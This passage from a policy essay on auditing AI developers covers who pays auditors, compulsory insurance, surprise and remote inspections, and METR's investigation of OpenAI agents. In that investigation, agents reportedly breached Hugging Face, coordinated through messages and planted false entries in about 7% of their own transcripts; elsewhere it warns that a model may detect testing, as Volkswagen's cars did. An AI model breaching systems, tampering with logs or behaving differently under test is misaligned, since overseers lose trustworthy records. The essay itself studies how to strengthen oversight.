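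New York's attorney general tried a partial remedy in 2008 by getting the rating agencies to agree to upfront payment for ratings. An agency could then earn something even if the bank disliked the rating. Similarly, under California's SB 813, an auditor's fee may not depend on its findings. In both cases, the client can still choose a different agency or auditor next time.

### The dam at Brumadinho

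In January 2019 a dam full of mining waste burst at Brumadinho in south-eastern Brazil and killed about 270 people. Its owner, the mining company Vale, had hired a Brazilian subsidiary of the German certifier TÜV SÜD to assess it. The subsidiary declared the dam stable four months before it collapsed, according to *Criminal trial opens in Brazil against Vale and TÜV Süd employees* (2026), a report from the legal campaign group ECCHR.

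Those facts are well established. In December 2019, an expert panel that Vale commissioned also found that the dam failed because waterlogged waste inside it suddenly lost its strength and flowed like a liquid. The panel did not look into who was to blame.

The dispute is about what the inspectors knew. Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *TÜV SÜD criminal investigation in Germany re role in Brumadinho dam collapse* says that TÜV SÜD's employees noticed that the dam lacked the required safety margin. They allegedly then switched to a new, faulty calculation method that gave an acceptable result, instead of refusing to sign. If a court agrees, Brumadinho will be a much clearer case of a captured auditor than the Karachi factory fire, where the inspector may have seen an unlocked door. TÜV SÜD has expressed condolences but not accepted responsibility.

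Courts in Germany and Brazil have yet to settle responsibility for the 2019 Brumadinho dam burst. Reuters' *Germany's TÜV Süd "shirking responsibility" over 2019 Brazil dam burst, court hears* (2021) reports that claimants accused TÜV SÜD of evading its responsibilities at the first German civil hearing, in September 2021. About 1,400 claimants are now seeking roughly €600 million from the company, according to Pogust Goodhead's *Brumadinho case advances in Germany as court hearing scheduled for May* (2026), a statement from the claimants' law firm. After three more days of hearings in May 2026, the Munich court had not decided whether TÜV SÜD was liable and planned to hear technical experts and witnesses. In Brazil, a criminal trial of 17 defendants opened in February 2026, with hearings due to continue into 2027. Munich prosecutors expect to finish their investigation around the end of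 2026.

No court has yet found that pressure from Vale produced the declaration, so the Brumadinho case doesn't prove that client payment corrupts auditors. But it does show how slowly liability works. An engineer deciding whether to sign in 2018 would have weighed the risk of upsetting the client that week by refusing against the risk of a lawsuit for signing, and that lawsuit is still unresolved eight years later.

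### Four ways to pay for an AI audit

Developers pay for some AI audits. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for Faculty's evaluators because it considers the work urgent, but would prefer pooled or government funding in the long term. Andrew Freedman of Fathom told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators that depend on developers for revenue could "start rubber-stamping stuff".

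Illinois tries to address this by barring developers from hiring auditors with which they share a financial interest. *Illinois ordered an audit of AI developers. Who will do it?* (2026), an opinion article in The Korea Times, argues that the rule would exclude many specialist evaluators because they have research relationships with developers. That claim seems too broad, since unpaid joint research need not create a financial interest. The ban also presumably doesn't cover the audit fee, because otherwise no auditor could be paid. So although it rules out other financial ties, the auditor still depends on the developer for its fee, a tie that Gujarat's reform removed.

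Some evaluators refuse payment. METR took no fee from OpenAI for investigating the breach of Hugging Face. It can afford this because donors have recently pledged it about five times the $13.6 million it received in 2024. But donations can fall quickly, and annual audits required by law need steadier funding. METR also has fewer than 50 full-time staff.

A government could instead charge developers a levy and assign the auditors itself. California's November 2026 report recommends that the state consider having officials assign evaluations. The cost of a system with both a levy and assigned auditors looks manageable. On the rough estimate given earlier, a yearly round of audits at the six companies that signed the White House Accord would take about 60 full-time specialists. Repeating a fifth of their work, as in Gujarat, would take 12 more. If each specialist cost $400,000 a year including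 overheads, the total would be about $29 million a year, or less than $5 million per company.

Assigning evaluators to developers also creates problems. A simple lottery might assign a biologist to audit a firewall, so officials would have to draw lots among evaluators qualified for each task. Developers would also need a way to reject an evaluator that works for a competitor, without being able to reject evaluators for being strict. If officials picked evaluators by hand, they could use the choice to punish or protect a company.

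| Who pays | What a harsh report may cost the auditor | What a careless report may cost the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | The next contract | Reputation, perhaps a licence |
| Nobody, or donors | Future access to the developer | Reputation and donations |
| A levy, with auditors assigned by lottery | Little, if the lottery is fair | Future assignments, if someone repeats the work |
| An insurer | Little, if the insurer wants the truth | The insurer's business, after an unexpected claim |

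### The case for compulsory insurance

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil shares Scholl's worry that licensed verifiers will be lenient as long as developers hire them, and he doubts that a government could police them well. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) proposes that developers carry liability insurance, so that the insurer judging their safety loses money when it is wrong.

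The developer would still choose and pay the insurer. But if the insurer charged a dangerous developer too little, it would have to pay the claims, and if it charged too much, it would lose the client. Its money would be at risk for the whole policy period, so it would have reason to keep monitoring the developer and to demand fixes. The insurer could hire specialists or pay an outside evaluator, which would be working for a client that wanted accurate results. The government would set the minimum coverage and check that insurers could pay.

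Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer with the forgotten internet route, must carry $1 billion of insurance. If proper isolation would lower the yearly chance of a full claim from 2% to 0.5%, the insurer's expected claims would fall from $20 million to $5 million a year. It would be worth the insurer spending a few million dollars to find the route and make Larkfield close it.

Weil points to Underwriters Laboratories, a product-testing organisation founded in 1894 with backing from fire insurers, who lost money when faulty wiring burned down buildings. Manufacturers now pay for its tests, an apparent conflict of interest, but Weil argues that the tests remain honest because customers don't want dangerous products in their own homes. An AI agent that breaks into a stranger's network harms neither its developer nor its user, so customers put much less pressure on the developer.

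### Losses too large or too rare to price

Insurance gives an insurer a reason to be careful only about losses it can pay. If a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening each year, the expected harm is $1 billion a year. An insurer with $10 billion of capital can lose only $10 billion, so its own expected loss is $10 million a year, and a premium based on that figure would reflect 1% of the expected harm.

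Weil accepts this. He would require insurers to disclose their risk assessments, make them liable for false ones, and leave extreme risks under public oversight. He also suggests making every frontier developer help pay for a catastrophe that any one of them causes. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) adds that developers would then have a reason to watch one another and might set up a shared insurer, as many of the largest American law firms have done. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests a catastrophe bond, where investors put up money in advance and stand to lose it if a defined disaster happens. Investors can't default because they have already paid, but the bond can't cover more than it raised.

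Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, disagrees with Weil about where insurance helps most. Trout would require cover for catastrophes but not for routine harms, which customers and ordinary lawsuits already do more to control. He favours a single specialised insurer for the few large developers, preferably one that they own jointly, and would bar each developer from insuring itself through its own subsidiary. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though it did not fund the research. His plan would focus the insurer on the risks that worry people most, but those are also the risks most likely to exhaust its capital.

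On the lack of data, Weil responds that insurers covered satellites and nuclear reactors before either had a record of losses. They could charge AI developers high prices at first and lower them for those that allowed close inspection. The earlier cases show that insurers can set a price for something new, but not that the price would reflect how safe a developer is.

Cyber insurance is a closer but less encouraging comparison. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* notes that this market took about 20 years to mature and never developed the means to verify clients' security. According to Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*, an insurer that scans a client's network, finds a weakness and does nothing about it can face a claim itself. Insurers may therefore prefer not to check. Clients also resist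 sharing internal data because the insurer might use it to refuse a payout.

Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* reports that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have already asked regulators for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots. If no insurer offered the required cover, the government would have to lower the requirement, stop the developers or provide the insurance itself. Trout (2024) proposed a compulsory government scheme with a fee for each training run, based on the amount of computing used. The fee would be simple to collect, but a careful developer would pay the same as a careless one with an equally large model unless officials also adjusted the fee for safety.

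Insurance can also make developers less careful, because the insurer pays for part of the damage. Trout judges insurance by whether the insurer's monitoring outweighs this effect, and he cites cases on both sides. Some insurers have enforced safety codes and paid for research, while others have underpriced risks to win customers or encouraged superficial compliance. Compulsory insurance seems most useful as a supplement to audits, for losses that insurers can pay.

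### Ties other than money

An unpaid evaluator still needs the developer to give it access. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who worked on the state's auditor laws, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators say to her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." For a group like METR, losing access may hurt more than losing a fee. An accountant who loses one client can look for another, but only a handful of companies build frontier models, and an evaluator that can't study them has little to publish.

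Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk. OpenAI fired three people shortly before announcing its outside assessors, saying they had violated its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired because of how they communicated with evaluators, and Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes this account. Whoever is right, employees who hear about the firings may tell evaluators less, and changing who pays the evaluator would not reassure them.

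A developer can also influence an evaluator by controlling publication. Even an evaluator with its own funding may agree to cut a sentence to get the rest of its report released. Financial Express' *Question mark over AI giants’ audits* suggests that an independent security expert, rather than the developer or the evaluator, make the final decision about what to withhold from the public. The published version would record any serious disagreement.

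In September 2026, more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter asking developers to give several evaluation groups the same access as their own safety staff. A developer that dropped one critical group would then still face the others. Compulsory insurance could also help, since an insurer could refuse to cover a developer that kept its records closed. Competition might weaken that threat, because another insurer could offer cover with fewer questions. A levy would not solve the problem unless the law also gave assigned auditors a right of access, and a developer might well be less open with an auditor it did not choose.

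### A trial of auditor assignment

To separate the effect of who chooses the auditor from the effect of who pays, researchers would have to vary the two independently. They could recruit 400 companies that already want an AI audit, such as those seeking ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, and plant one harmless fault in each, as in the proposed study of vetting. One coin toss would decide whether a company chose its auditor or got one by lottery from the same approved list, and a second would decide whether the company or a central pool paid the fee. Every audit would have the same fee, access and instructions to the auditor.

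The researchers would then check whether the auditor found the fault and whether the final report mentioned it. Leaving out a fault that the auditor found is a sign of leniency, while missing the fault may only show a lack of skill. An auditor who wants to overlook a fault may not record finding it, so the researchers would need automatic logs of what each auditor examined.

Suppose auditors chosen by the client leave out 30% of the faults they find, and assigned auditors leave out 15%. The study would need about 240 discovered faults to detect that difference reliably. If auditors found 60% of the planted faults, 400 companies would be enough. The same 400 could also be used to test the effects of who pays the auditor and of telling auditors in advance that someone will repeat their work, with a separate random assignment for each. Testing whether two changes work only in combination, as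 the Gujarat researchers suspected, would take roughly four times as many companies.

The trial should run for at least two years, and companies that choose their auditor should be free to replace it after the first year. Otherwise auditors would have no repeat business to protect, and the trial could not measure the pressure it was designed to study.

Smaller companies would give a cautious estimate for frontier developers, whose evaluators have fewer alternative clients. The six companies that signed the Accord could run their own version by using a lottery to assign half of the claims under audit to an evaluator the company chose and half to one it did not. If each company had ten claims checked a year, this would produce 60 comparisons a year, and a clear answer would take at least four years.

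## How much must auditors see on site?

An auditor with no reason to lie can still be wrong if the company controls what it sees. Two manufacturers did this on a very large scale, one by preparing its factory for visits and the other by programming its cars to recognise a test.

### Unapproved silicone at PIP

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made breast implants. To sell them in the European Union, it needed a certificate from a notified body, a private certifier that a national government has appointed to check products. PIP hired TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier and a different company from TÜV SÜD, which assessed the Brumadinho dam.

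France's medical-products regulator, Afssaps, reported in *Situation Update on Checking Procedures Performed by the Health Authorities* (2012) that the notified body reviewed the implant's design file and the factory's quality system, then normally audited the premises once a year. The manufacturer had to tell the notified body before changing a raw material, so the system relied on PIP to report the change that mattered most.

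According to Afssaps' *Silicone filled breast implants manufactured by Poly Implant Prosthese (PIP)* (2010), most of the implants PIP made from 2001 onwards contained a different silicone gel from the one in its certification file. PIP did not report the change. It made the gel from cheaper industrial silicone that had not been approved for use in the body. TÜV Rheinland gave about ten days' notice of its visits. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, and former employees told French police that staff removed the containers of industrial silicone and the related paperwork before the auditors arrived.

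TÜV Rheinland has defended its work by citing more than a dozen on-site audits and 10,000 pages of documents, the figures in the title of Clinica's *10,000 pages of PIP docs and more than a dozen on-site audits*. Judging by these figures, repeated visits seem to achieve little when the company can prepare for each one.

Ruptured implants eventually exposed the fraud. Afssaps noticed more ruptures in late 2009 and, after several unsuccessful exchanges with the company, sent inspectors for three days in March 2010. They found the wrong gel, according to Afssaps' *PIP Silicone Gel Pre-filled Implants* (2011). By then the inspectors had a specific reason to be suspicious. An earlier inspection by French officials, in 2001, had not stopped the practice. The regulator was also slow to act. It could have withdrawn the implants in 2007 or 2008, according to a confidential report by one of its own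 staff, cited in de Pracontal's *French medical watchdog slow to act over faulty breast implant scandal*.

TÜV Rheinland could have visited without warning, because the 1993 directive on medical devices said that a notified body "may pay unannounced visits to the manufacturer" and test products while there (quoted in Packaging Digest, 2015). But the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that the directive gave notified bodies no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records, although they had to act if they had evidence that a device might not comply.

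After the scandal, the European Commission's *Commission Recommendation of 24 September 2013 on the audits and assessments* (2013) advised notified bodies to make unannounced visits in addition to their ordinary audits. According to MedTech Intelligence, the minimum was one visit every three years, by at least two auditors for at least a day, at the manufacturer's expense. The recommendation was not binding, but an EU regulation that has applied since 2021 makes unannounced visits compulsory, though it requires only one every five years. A one-day visit on that schedule covers about one working day in 1,250, so most of its value probably comes from the company not knowing which day it will be.

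The recommendation also includes a check that does not depend on surprise. Where a manufacturer might swap raw materials, auditors should compare the amount of approved material it bought with the number of products it finished. For example, a factory that makes 100,000 implants a year, each containing 300 grams of gel, needs 30 tonnes. If its invoices show only 3 tonnes of the approved gel, the auditor knows something is wrong without finding any hidden gel.

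An auditor could do the same with an AI developer's computing. Suppose the training records of Larkfield, the invented developer from earlier examples, add up to 60 million processor-hours, but its data centres supplied 90 million. Larkfield would have to account for the other 30 million, and the auditor could ask to see what ran during those hours.

### Volkswagen's laboratory tests

Volkswagen's diesel cars could detect an emissions test without the company knowing when it would take place. Regulators measured exhaust in a laboratory, where the car ran on rollers and followed a published sequence of speeds. Volkswagen's software detected this sequence from signs such as the position of the steering wheel and how long the engine had been running. It turned the pollution controls fully on during the test and turned them down on the road.

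In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University, working for the nonprofit International Council on Clean Transportation, attached portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. The two Volkswagens emitted roughly 5 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, while the third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within it. Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year. It admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators threatened not to approve its next models. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software used to cheat emissions tests. The EU began requiring road tests for new models in 2017.

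Auditors need to see normal operation, which being on site doesn't guarantee and doesn't always require. TÜV Rheinland's auditors visited PIP's factory but did not see how it normally made implants. The West Virginia researchers saw how Volkswagen's cars normally ran without access to the company's premises or software.

An AI developer can prepare for an audit when the date is agreed in advance, as PIP did, and a model may detect that it is being tested, as Volkswagen's cars did.

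### Trials of surprise visits to hospitals

The PIP case suggests that auditors who arrive unannounced should find more problems. Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues (2017) tested this in Denmark in *Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys*. They randomly assigned 12 public hospitals to unannounced accreditation inspections and 11 to announced ones. All 23 hospitals received a date on which the inspectors would report to managers, and were led to expect the inspection in the two days before it. The inspectors came when expected at the 11 hospitals in the announced group and about three months early at the other 12.

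Inspectors working in pairs, one doctor and one nurse, rated hospital departments on 113 indicators and produced 16,202 usable ratings. The hospitals fully met the standard in 96.0% of ratings after a surprise visit and 96.5% after an announced one. After adjustment, the rate was 0.6 percentage points lower with surprise visits, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.5 points lower to 1.3 points higher. The researchers also found no significant difference on the standards that matter most for patient safety.

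This is the most direct test of surprise visits, but it can't show that advance notice is harmless when a company has something to hide. The researchers had agreed not to publish individual results or let them affect accreditation, so managers who knew the date had no formal incentive to prepare. Ratings from the same hospital were also more alike than the researchers assumed when planning the trial, which made it less able to detect a difference. About 96% of ratings were already perfect, so surprise visits could uncover little.

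An earlier Australian pilot, cited by Ehlers and colleagues, suggested by contrast that more organisations would fail if inspectors came at short notice. Australia ran another trial in 2017 and then made short-notice assessment compulsory for all hospitals, according to *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals’ Patient Safety*. Short notice can mean 48 hours, enough time to tidy a ward but probably not to retrain its staff.

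The Joint Commission, a private accreditor, inspects American hospitals without notice. In *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals*, Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017) used Medicare records from 1,984 hospitals between 2008 and 2012 to study patient outcomes during these inspections. They compared 244,787 patients admitted in inspection weeks with about 1.46 million admitted in the three weeks before and after.

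Among patients admitted during an inspection, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of patients admitted at other times. After adjustment for differences between patients, the gap was 0.12 percentage points, or about one fewer death per 830 admissions. The gap was larger in major teaching hospitals, where the rate fell from 6.41% to 5.93% during inspections. Death rates rose again after the inspectors left.

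The comparison is fairly convincing because hospitals did not choose the week. In Harvard Chan School's *Patients’ chance of dying decreases during hospital inspections*, Michael Barnett compares the effect to drivers slowing down when they see a police car. Nobody knows exactly what staff did differently, because the researchers found no significant change in the other outcomes they measured, such as a common hospital infection. If Barnett is right, however, even inspectors who arrive unannounced see better care than patients get in an ordinary week, because staff who had no chance to prepare can still behave differently while the inspectors are in the building.

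### Inspections and injuries at work

An inspection can also be useful if it makes the company fix problems. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 Californian workplaces that safety regulators had randomly picked for inspection with 409 similar workplaces they had not picked. Relative to the second group, injuries at the inspected workplaces fell by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%. The confidence interval for the fall in injuries was wide, from about 2% to 18%.

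*Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* studies workplaces chosen at random for inspection, but its comparison group was not random. The researchers didn't have the list from which regulators had drawn the inspected workplaces, so they built the comparison group by matching workplaces on industry, region and similar features. The US Department of Labor therefore rates the causal evidence as moderate in a review with the same title, though it notes that injuries in the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections.

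The same three researchers later studied inspections that were assigned truly at random. Between 2001 and 2010, the federal safety agency OSHA randomly selected which of 13,251 dangerous workplaces to inspect. According to *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, the foundation that supported the work, serious injuries were 3% lower at the selected workplaces over about four years, and 4% lower at those OSHA actually inspected. The result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07).

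The published paper, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), reports a larger effect, with each inspection leading to 9% fewer serious injuries over five years. It follows workplaces for longer and may also have allowed for the fact that OSHA soon inspected about a quarter of the unselected workplaces anyway. A reasonable reading is that these inspections reduce injuries modestly, by between 3% and 10%.

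Johnson and colleagues also estimate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by sending its inspectors where they would make the most difference. Simply choosing the workplaces with the most expected injuries would have done nearly as well. An AI auditor with a month could similarly start with the systems that hold the most dangerous models, then check a smaller random sample of the rest.

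### Why the results differ

The Danish researchers studied whether surprise helps inspectors find faults. The American hospital study measured how staff behave while inspectors are present, and the workplace studies measured whether a company is safer in the years after an inspection. An inspection could easily do well by one of these measures and badly by another. For instance, hospital staff might behave better than usual during an inspection, and the inspectors might miss most of the hospital's faults but still frighten its managers into improving it.

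The Danish hospitals also faced no consequences in the trial, whereas American hospitals could lose accreditation and the workplaces could be fined. Companies are more likely to prepare for an audit, and to act on its findings, when failing has consequences. The Danish result may therefore be a reasonable guide to a voluntary AI audit with no penalties, but a poor one to an audit that could delay a model's release.

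The most useful difference for AI audits is probably how quickly a company can hide a fault. A hospital can't write and teach a new procedure for cardiac arrest in ten days, so advance notice makes little difference to what the inspector finds. PIP could move its containers in an hour. Network settings are even quicker to change, so an auditor who looks only at today's settings has to check them without warning the company. A year of training records would be much harder to rewrite, because the new version would still have to agree with the bills, the messages and the memories of the people involved, so advance notice matters less when auditing those records.

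### Remote audits since 2020

Travel restrictions in 2020 forced certifiers, hospital accreditors and regulators to work by video call and file transfer. Much of the published work on these remote audits is weaker evidence than it could have been, because it only records the opinions of auditors and their clients. ISO and the accreditation organisations IAF and ILAC ran a large opinion survey in 2021, and respondents broadly supported remote methods. But clients may like remote audits because auditors find fewer faults that way, and auditors can't report faults they were never shown.

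Comparing audits from before and during the pandemic doesn't solve the problem either, because the companies were also operating differently. No published trial appears to have randomly assigned companies to remote or on-site audits and counted what each missed. Some regulators have been cautious. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, greatly expanded its remote reviews of drug makers' records during the pandemic but does not count such a review as an inspection.

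Until somebody runs that trial, it seems safest to judge remote audits by the kind of evidence they need. On a video tour of PIP's factory, an employee would have chosen where to point the camera. A remote audit of PIP's invoices might have caught the fraud if the auditor had also obtained copies from the suppliers.

### What "on site" means when the evidence is digital

Most evidence about an AI developer consists of logs, code, permissions and messages, which are not tied to a physical location. ISO's rules for certifiers already count remote access to an electronic site as on-site work. That is sensible if the auditor can look around as freely as a visitor to a factory could, for example by opening records the developer had not planned to show.

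To get the digital equivalent of a good factory visit, auditors need to:

- write their own searches and choose which records to open
- see past settings as well as current ones
- work without the company watching their searches and preparing for the next one
- speak to staff without a manager present

The second of these can partly replace surprise. Suppose Larkfield closes its forgotten internet route the night before an announced audit. The current firewall rules will look correct, but the history of changes will show that someone removed a connection at 11 p.m. This works only if Larkfield's engineers can't edit the history, perhaps because the system automatically copies it to storage they don't control. The third is why EU officials evaluating a model can order its developer to stop logging what the officials do.

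Auditors still need to be on site in some cases, such as to check whether a stranger could walk into a data centre and remove a disk. Some sensitive documents can also be read only on the premises, and some casual conversations happen only there.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors' access to be proportionate to the audit's scope and the level of assurance it offers. They list model internals, training processes, compute allocation, governance records and interviews among the things auditors may need. The table applies this idea to five claims a developer might make, showing the least access that could plausibly test each one. That access would fit somewhere around the second of their four AI Assurance Levels.

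| Developer's claim | Least access that could test it | What a review of documents would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Weight security: only approved staff can copy a model's weights | Live permissions and access logs for every place that stores weights; an attempt to copy a harmless dummy file; a visit to the data centre if the claim covers physical theft | A forgotten backup, or an old account that still works |
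| Training records: the records cover all the training that went into a model | Original run records and code, which the auditor can search, and computing totals from a separate source | A run that somebody left out of the records |
| Internal use: staff use unreleased models only for approved purposes | Usage logs for all internal models, the list of exceptions, and interviews with staff the auditor picks | Unapproved use through an approved account |
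| Incident reporting: the company reports every serious incident | Raw alerts and engineers' notes, including those the company decided were not incidents; interviews with the people on duty | An incident that somebody classified as a minor fault |
| Freedom to object: staff can raise safety concerns without punishment | Private interviews with current and former staff, whom the auditor picks from a complete list; severance agreements; records of past complaints and what happened to the people who made them | Concerns that people were too afraid to write down |

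For incident reporting, the auditor has to start from the alerts, because a list of reported incidents can't reveal an unreported one. If Larkfield had 3,000 alerts last year and reported four incidents, the auditor would sample from the other 2,996 and ask why each sampled alert didn't count as an incident.

Checking whether employees are free to object takes the most human contact and the least technology. If none of Larkfield's 500 researchers filed a complaint last year, they may have had nothing to complain about, or they may have been afraid. The records would look the same either way. Former employees can help, since the company has less power over them, though some will have a grudge and others will have signed agreements not to criticise it.

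### What METR needed at OpenAI

METR's investigation at OpenAI in summer 2026 is a useful example because the investigators explained where their data came from. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) investigates what OpenAI's agents did during the breach of Hugging Face in July, and why. The investigators visited OpenAI three times, for six days in total, because the data from the first two visits left questions and gaps.

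For the first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. OpenAI had chosen these by searching for signs of the intrusion. That method suits finding the most relevant material, but it can't reliably show how many agents took part or what the less obvious participants were doing. The investigators noted that the data were incomplete. For the third visit, OpenAI used a much simpler rule and supplied every run that matched a search for the place where the agents had exchanged messages during the incident. This produced 1,196 transcripts, some of which overlapped with the first set.

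The investigators also checked whether the transcripts were complete, using more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. They picked 100 messages at random, tried to find the agent that had written each one, and estimated that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the messages. But parts of many transcripts were missing, so they estimated that they could see only a little over 90% of the activity.

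The investigators needed more than records, so they spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, partly to learn how the company had put the data together. They had also misread a recurring word in the messages, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name. An auditor reading the same files off site might never have discovered the mistake.

The agents had also tampered with some of the evidence, adding small false entries to about 7% of the transcripts as experiments. The investigators found no sign of large-scale tampering but could not rule it out. Only people could alter PIP's invoices, but an AI agent with enough access might be able to change the log of its own actions. Auditors of AI developers will therefore need logs that neither the models nor the staff can alter. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues more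 generally that oversight of AI begins too late without records made at the time.

Longer visits alone would not have let the investigators read all the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens (word fragments). If the 1,300 or so transcripts averaged 2 million tokens and a person could read 20,000 tokens an hour, reading them all would take one person about 65 years of full-time work. The investigators therefore gave much of the analysis to AI agents, and more time on site would mainly have let them check more of that work by hand.

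OpenAI also limited the investigation. The dates it set excluded earlier incidents during training and a later breach of its own systems, and its planned fixes were out of scope too. The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version and had the others paraphrased. The investigators say OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it.

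With a cooperative company, three people on site for six days could establish roughly what the agents had done, but not whether OpenAI's fixes would prevent it from happening again. METR has since said that a full independent investigation should also trace the cause to particular training runs, if possible, and judge whether the planned fixes address it. That could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

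### Why the list matters more than the sample

Auditors usually check a sample, and a fairly small random sample can work well. Suppose Larkfield carried out 1,000 training runs last year and 20 of them broke a rule, for example by giving a model access to the internet. If an auditor picks 50 runs at random, she has about a 64% chance of including at least one of the 20. With 150 runs, the chance is about 95%.

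These figures hold only if she recognises every violation she sees. If she notices only half of them, perhaps because the evidence is buried in a long transcript, her chance of catching at least one with a sample of 150 falls to about 79%.

They also assume Larkfield gives her the complete list. If someone removes 15 of the 20 bad runs, a sample of 150 has about a 56% chance of including at least one of the remaining five. If someone removes all 20, the chance is zero, however many runs she checks. She could still truthfully write that she had examined a large random sample and found no bad runs.

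Bad runs can be left out without any dishonesty. Larkfield's database might omit runs that crashed or that one team launched with an older tool, and the bad runs might be among them. OpenAI's first set of transcripts was incomplete even though, as far as anyone knows, the company was not trying to mislead METR.

Auditors can solve this by testing the list before sampling from it, as METR's investigators did with their 100 messages. Larkfield's auditor could take 100 jobs at random from the data centre's billing records and look for each one on the list of training runs. If the list lacked 20 of the 1,000 runs, she would have about an 88% chance of finding at least one gap. She would then know not to trust the list and could ask why the run was missing. Whoever edited the list must not be able to edit the billing records too, so an outside cloud provider's invoices would be better than Larkfield's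 own spreadsheet.

For this reason, an auditor with two days at a developer might do well to spend the first finding out where the lists came from. A desk reviewer usually can't trace them, but an auditor with live access to two separate systems often can, even from another city.

### How to find out how much presence is enough

Researchers could test how much being on site helps auditors by having several teams audit the same developer with different levels of access. As in the studies proposed earlier, the developer would plant harmless faults beforehand. One team would get only documents. A second would also get live remote access, and a third would add private interviews with staff. A fourth would spend several months inside the company. The researchers would record the faults each team found, its false alarms and its cost.

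One round of the study would be enough to detect the larger gaps. If the team with documents found 20% of the faults and the team with live access found 60%, about 25 planted faults would reliably show the difference. Planting five at each of the six companies that signed the White House Accord would provide 30. Detecting a smaller gap would take longer. If interviews raised the share of faults found from 60% to 75%, the study would need about 150 faults, or five rounds.

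The study should also correct the main weakness of the Danish trial by giving some employees a reason to hide faults. The developer could ask a few of them to conceal half of the faults and pay them a bonus for each one the auditors missed. A coin toss would decide whether the auditors gave ten days' notice or none. If notice affected detection of only the concealed faults, developers and regulators would know that a surprise visit is worth the trouble when people may be hiding something.

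A cheaper study would copy the American hospital research and need no planted faults. Developers' systems already record events such as exceptions to security rules, alerts that staff dismissed and logins to unreleased models. Researchers could compare the weekly counts of these events during an audit visit with those in the three weeks before and the three weeks after. If Larkfield's engineers granted 40 exceptions in a normal week and 25 while auditors were in the building, the auditors would not be seeing normal operation. For evaluators who stay for months, researchers could check whether the count gradually returned to 40 as staff got used to them.

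Neither study would produce one number of days that suits every audit. Auditors might find nearly every problem with weight security through live access, but most problems with staff's freedom to object through interviews. Researchers should therefore report results separately for each kind of claim.

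## Do inspectors who work inside a company stay independent?

An evaluator who spends months inside a developer learns things that a visitor would miss, such as which alerts the engineers ignore. But she also spends time with the people whose work she judges, and may come to see problems the way they do. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic compared its agreement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators keep permanent inspectors at the largest banks. Official reviews found that some of those inspectors had become too deferential.

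### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began stationing inspectors at power plants in 1978 and expanded the programme after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. Most sites have at least two inspectors, who visit the control room, read the operators' logs, watch maintenance and safety tests, and check whether the company repairs the faults it records.

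Federal rules require the plant to give inspectors a rent-free office and "immediate unfettered access", equivalent to a regular employee's. Plant staff may not warn one another that an inspector has arrived, unless the inspector asks them to. This ban preserves some of the surprise that a permanent inspector would otherwise lose. At Larkfield, the invented AI developer, an engineer would break a similar rule by messaging her team that an evaluator had just opened the training logs.

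The NRC has traditionally limited inspectors to seven years at one site. Its employees, their spouses and their young children may not own shares in companies on a list of nuclear businesses. A criminal law that covers all federal employees requires an inspector who is negotiating for a job with the plant's owner to stop working on matters that affect the owner. The NRC also sends managers to watch the resident inspectors at work and specialist teams to inspect subjects such as fire protection. People away from the plant help decide how serious each finding is.

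These safeguards did not prevent a near-disaster at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In March 2002, workers found that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold in the cooling water. The acid had been leaking for years while resident inspectors worked at the plant. The NRC's inspector general later found that a resident inspector had known about acid deposits in 2000 but had not recognised what they meant.

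The clearer failure of independence happened at NRC headquarters. In late 2001, staff drafted an order to shut the plant for an inspection by the end of the year, but the agency let the plant run until February. The inspector general concluded that the agency allowed the delay largely to spare the owner expense. Officials who never worked at the plant were also lenient, which suggests that a company can influence a regulator without daily contact.

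### Examiners who work inside banks

Two American regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Reserve, kept teams at the largest banks for years before the 2008 crisis. Their examiners met managers regularly, read internal risk reports and examined particular businesses in more depth.

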